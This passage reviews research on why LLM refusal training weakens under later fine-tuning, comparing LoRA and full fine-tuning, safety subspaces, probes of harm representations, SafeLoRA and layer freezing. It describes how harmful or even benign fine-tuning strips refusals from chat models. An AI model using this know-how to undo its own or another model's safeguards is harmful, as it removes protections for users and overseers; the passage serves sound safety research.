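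Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has its own subspace. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and found the strongest directions in the difference. They then fine-tuned the chat models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. The share of the update in those directions was no larger for harmful data than for maths. Keeping that part preserved more of both the gain in maths and the harmful behaviour than keeping the part in random directions did.

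Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and its average harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then tried to remove the harm by deleting the part of the update in the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they deleted random directions, and maths accuracy fell faster. The results were similar for models whose safety training used Direct Preference Optimization.

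SafeLoRA, a defence that projects an adapter's update onto a subspace of this kind, has had mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% for a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on maths, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than ordinary LoRA (69.9% against 74.1%) and gave harmful answers more often (6.7% against 3.6%). It therefore seems possible to usefully separate safety from ability in some cases, but SafeLoRA doesn't do so reliably.

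Ponkshe and colleagues' results are also compatible with a single refusal direction. They compared two updates by calculating the overlap between the subspaces spanned by each update's main directions, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. For example, two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.024. If they share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the expected overlap rises only to about 0.034, so this measure could easily miss a shared direction that controls refusal.

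Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison of internal states has a similar limit, because harmful and harmless requests can vary along the same directions and still have different averages. A simple classifier could then separate them perfectly. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that deleting a large block of directions can protect safety, but not to doubt that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

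### What changes when refusals weaken

If a model refuses less after fine-tuning, it may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as before and answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested which happens in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on five harmless datasets, three with general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two with specific tasks (GSM8K maths problems and medical exam questions). They used LoRA for 120 versions and full fine-tuning for 18, with three random seeds for each combination of model, dataset and method.

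Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, meaning that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of these cases came from training on general instructions. In the seven original models of standard design, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The eighth is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The task datasets left refusal intact in every model except OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

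Cao and colleagues then trained probes on each original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. A new probe could have shown only that the information was still somewhere in the model, whereas an unchanged one tests whether the model still represents it in the same way. They read the internal states at two places: the last token of the request, and the last token before the answer begins, which belongs to the chat format. They measured the separation between the two kinds of request by

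d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless ones) / (pooled standard deviation)

At the end of the request, all 138 models kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were. The more harmful compliance rose, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87).

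The harmful requests that a model answered had moved the furthest toward the harmless ones. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the average for harmful ones, their median just before the answer was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the harmful requests that the model still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

Part of the loss before the answer comes from a general change at that point, because fine-tuning teaches the model new ways to begin its answers. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation there, keeping 58% of its separation in the models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. New probes trained on each fine-tuned model kept 67% where refusals had weakened, so some of the information had moved to other directions instead of disappearing.

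The near-perfect result at the request depends partly on the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the request and 46% before the answer. The loss is still larger before the answer, but for these sources it is too strong to claim that nothing changes at the request. Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

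The ability to recognise harm may come entirely from pre-training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained similar probes on three base models without safety training. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the chat versions, where 0.5 is chance. Safety training may therefore mostly connect this existing knowledge to the start of the answer, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' account.

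This knowledge also remains detectable while a model is writing. Partway through harmful answers, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Probes detected harm clearly at these inserted tokens, and more clearly the longer the answer had run. They detected it much less clearly at the answer's own tokens.

Harmful training data may do more damage inside the model. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a few harmful examples. The model's states moved away from its refusal directions, and the directions themselves shifted. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues, who also found that the gap along the refusal direction shrank just before the answer. A different direction, which represents harm at the end of the request, survived in their models.

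### LoRA and full fine-tuning after safety training

Cao and colleagues used both methods on two of the chat models. The table gives average harmful compliance over three seeds, in percent:

| Model | Training | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.7 before) | LoRA | 46.9 | 45.2 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.7 before) | Full | 79.3 | 68.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (3.1 before) | LoRA | 25.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
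| Qwen3-8B (3.1 before) | Full | 47.2 | 46.5 | 62.1 |

Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did in every case. Harmful compliance in individual runs ranged from 41% to 84% with full fine-tuning and from 23% to 59% with LoRA. The two methods also differed in ways other than rank, so these results don't establish that low rank protects refusals from later training.

Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. This is the usual ratio of ten, but they did not tune either rate. The best ratio is higher in short runs, and these runs lasted only 200 steps, so LoRA may have got less far through its training. Full fine-tuning did change the models more. It moved Llama's internal states at the end of the request by 1.0 to 1.5 times the original distance between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 times for LoRA. The fully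 fine-tuned models also wrote less fluently, which could mean their learning rate was too high.

Another difference was that the rank-16 adapters covered only the attention matrices, while full fine-tuning could also change the feed-forward layers directly. The probes lost the most separation in the outputs of the feed-forward layers, so those layers may matter more for refusal. Cao and colleagues did not vary the rank, placement or learning rate separately, or report how well each model had learned the new data, so their comparison can't show that low rank caused the smaller loss.

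Low rank doesn't prevent a large loss of safety either. The Ministral version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests had the same rank-16 adapters, although the original model already complied with 24.3%.

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappeared when the new data were harmful. Lee and colleagues found that both methods reduced Llama-3.1-8B's explicit refusals from more than 90% to zero. The methods could still have differed in how quickly they reached zero.

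Lee and colleagues mainly tested whether freezing certain layers can preserve refusals. In six chat models fine-tuned on harmful data, they found a depth at which restoring the original internal states brought refusals back. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. This helped several models when the data contained only a few harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples, all six models still lost nearly all their refusals, because training removed them through the unfrozen layers instead.

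### How much the measurement matters

The choice of test can change the apparent effect of fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, with adapters on either the query and value matrices or all linear layers. After training on multiple-choice questions, some Qwen models answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the safety classifier labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers for the most accurate Qwen3-8B version rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but much of that rise may be due to this kind of misclassification.

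Different safety tests also disagreed about the same model. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. The smallest Llama model gave fewer harmful answers between the first and fifth passes through Alpaca, yet complied with more requests. (A model can comply with a request in a safe way, for example by giving only general information.)

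Cao and colleagues avoid some of these problems by having two AI judges label every answer, with a separate category for incoherent text. The judges agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA answers. But the researchers trained on only 1,600 examples per run. The earlier finding that safety fell in the first two passes through the data and then partly recovered suggests that longer runs could give a different gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

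The main averages in *Safety Measurements* combine both ranks and both placements, and the experiments did not include full fine-tuning. The experiments show how much results can vary with the set-up, but not whether rank affects durability.

### What removal by an adapter shows

Lermen and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning with LoRA can undo the safety training of a large Llama 2 chat model. Removing a behaviour can take a much simpler change than building it, so this result doesn't show that the original safety training was a small, low-rank change.

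Suppose a model adds up evidence from 100 separate features of a request and refuses if the total is above a threshold. Safety training might need a rank-100 update to collect that evidence. A later change that only raised the threshold would stop the refusals and leave all 100 features in place. Because that change has a single degree of freedom whatever the rank of the safety update, we can't use it to infer that rank. Cao and colleagues' results look somewhat like this, since the model still distinguishes harmful requests but becomes less likely to refuse them.

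The same problem affects some evidence that safety is low-rank. Zhou and colleagues estimate their safety update by fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers and reversing the change in its weights. The update therefore reflects how that model lost its safety, and the developer's training may have changed the weights quite differently. The update can still restore refusals, since reversing a simple change may be enough.

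Even the changes that undo safety training aren't always confined to a few directions. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models briefly on harmful data, and deleting the two strongest directions of each update restored refusals to between 76% and 100%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training set-up reduced the recovery from 99% of the original refusals to 74% in one case and 35% in another.

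If developers updated all the weights when training these chat models, adapters can't have caused their fragility. According to Cao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 had supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization, OLMo 2 had both plus reinforcement learning, and Mistral AI has not described its method for Ministral. This doesn't establish whether training changed all the weights. It probably did, since large developers have little need for LoRA's savings, but this is an assumption.

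The case is stronger for the Tulu model in which Mukherjee and colleagues measured almost full-rank updates. Its preference training probably did not use an ordinary adapter, though merging one into the weights could cause rounding errors that raise the measured rank. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned what appears to be the same model on harmful data, and its refusal rate fell from at least 99% to between 1% and 6%. If its developers trained the full model rather than an adapter, a high-rank update was not enough to make its refusals durable.

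Adapters could still make safety training less durable. A low-rank update concentrates its whole effect in a few directions, so later training that disturbs them could remove most of it, while an update spread over hundreds of directions might lose only part. Shuttleworth and colleagues' classification models did forget earlier tasks fastest at the lowest ranks. But if adapters and full fine-tuning both mostly change how answers begin, later training may damage both equally.

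None of the experiments described here settles whether adapter rank affects how durable safety training is, because they compare methods of later fine-tuning, not methods of safety training. A direct test would start from one base model and teach it to refuse using the same data, with adapters of several ranks and with full fine-tuning. Researchers would merge the adapters into the weights and choose versions matched on how often they comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. They would then fine-tune every version identically on harmless data and compare how quickly the refusals weakened. In Cao and colleagues' study, harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between seeds of the same run, so such a test would need many seeds to detect a modest effect of rank.
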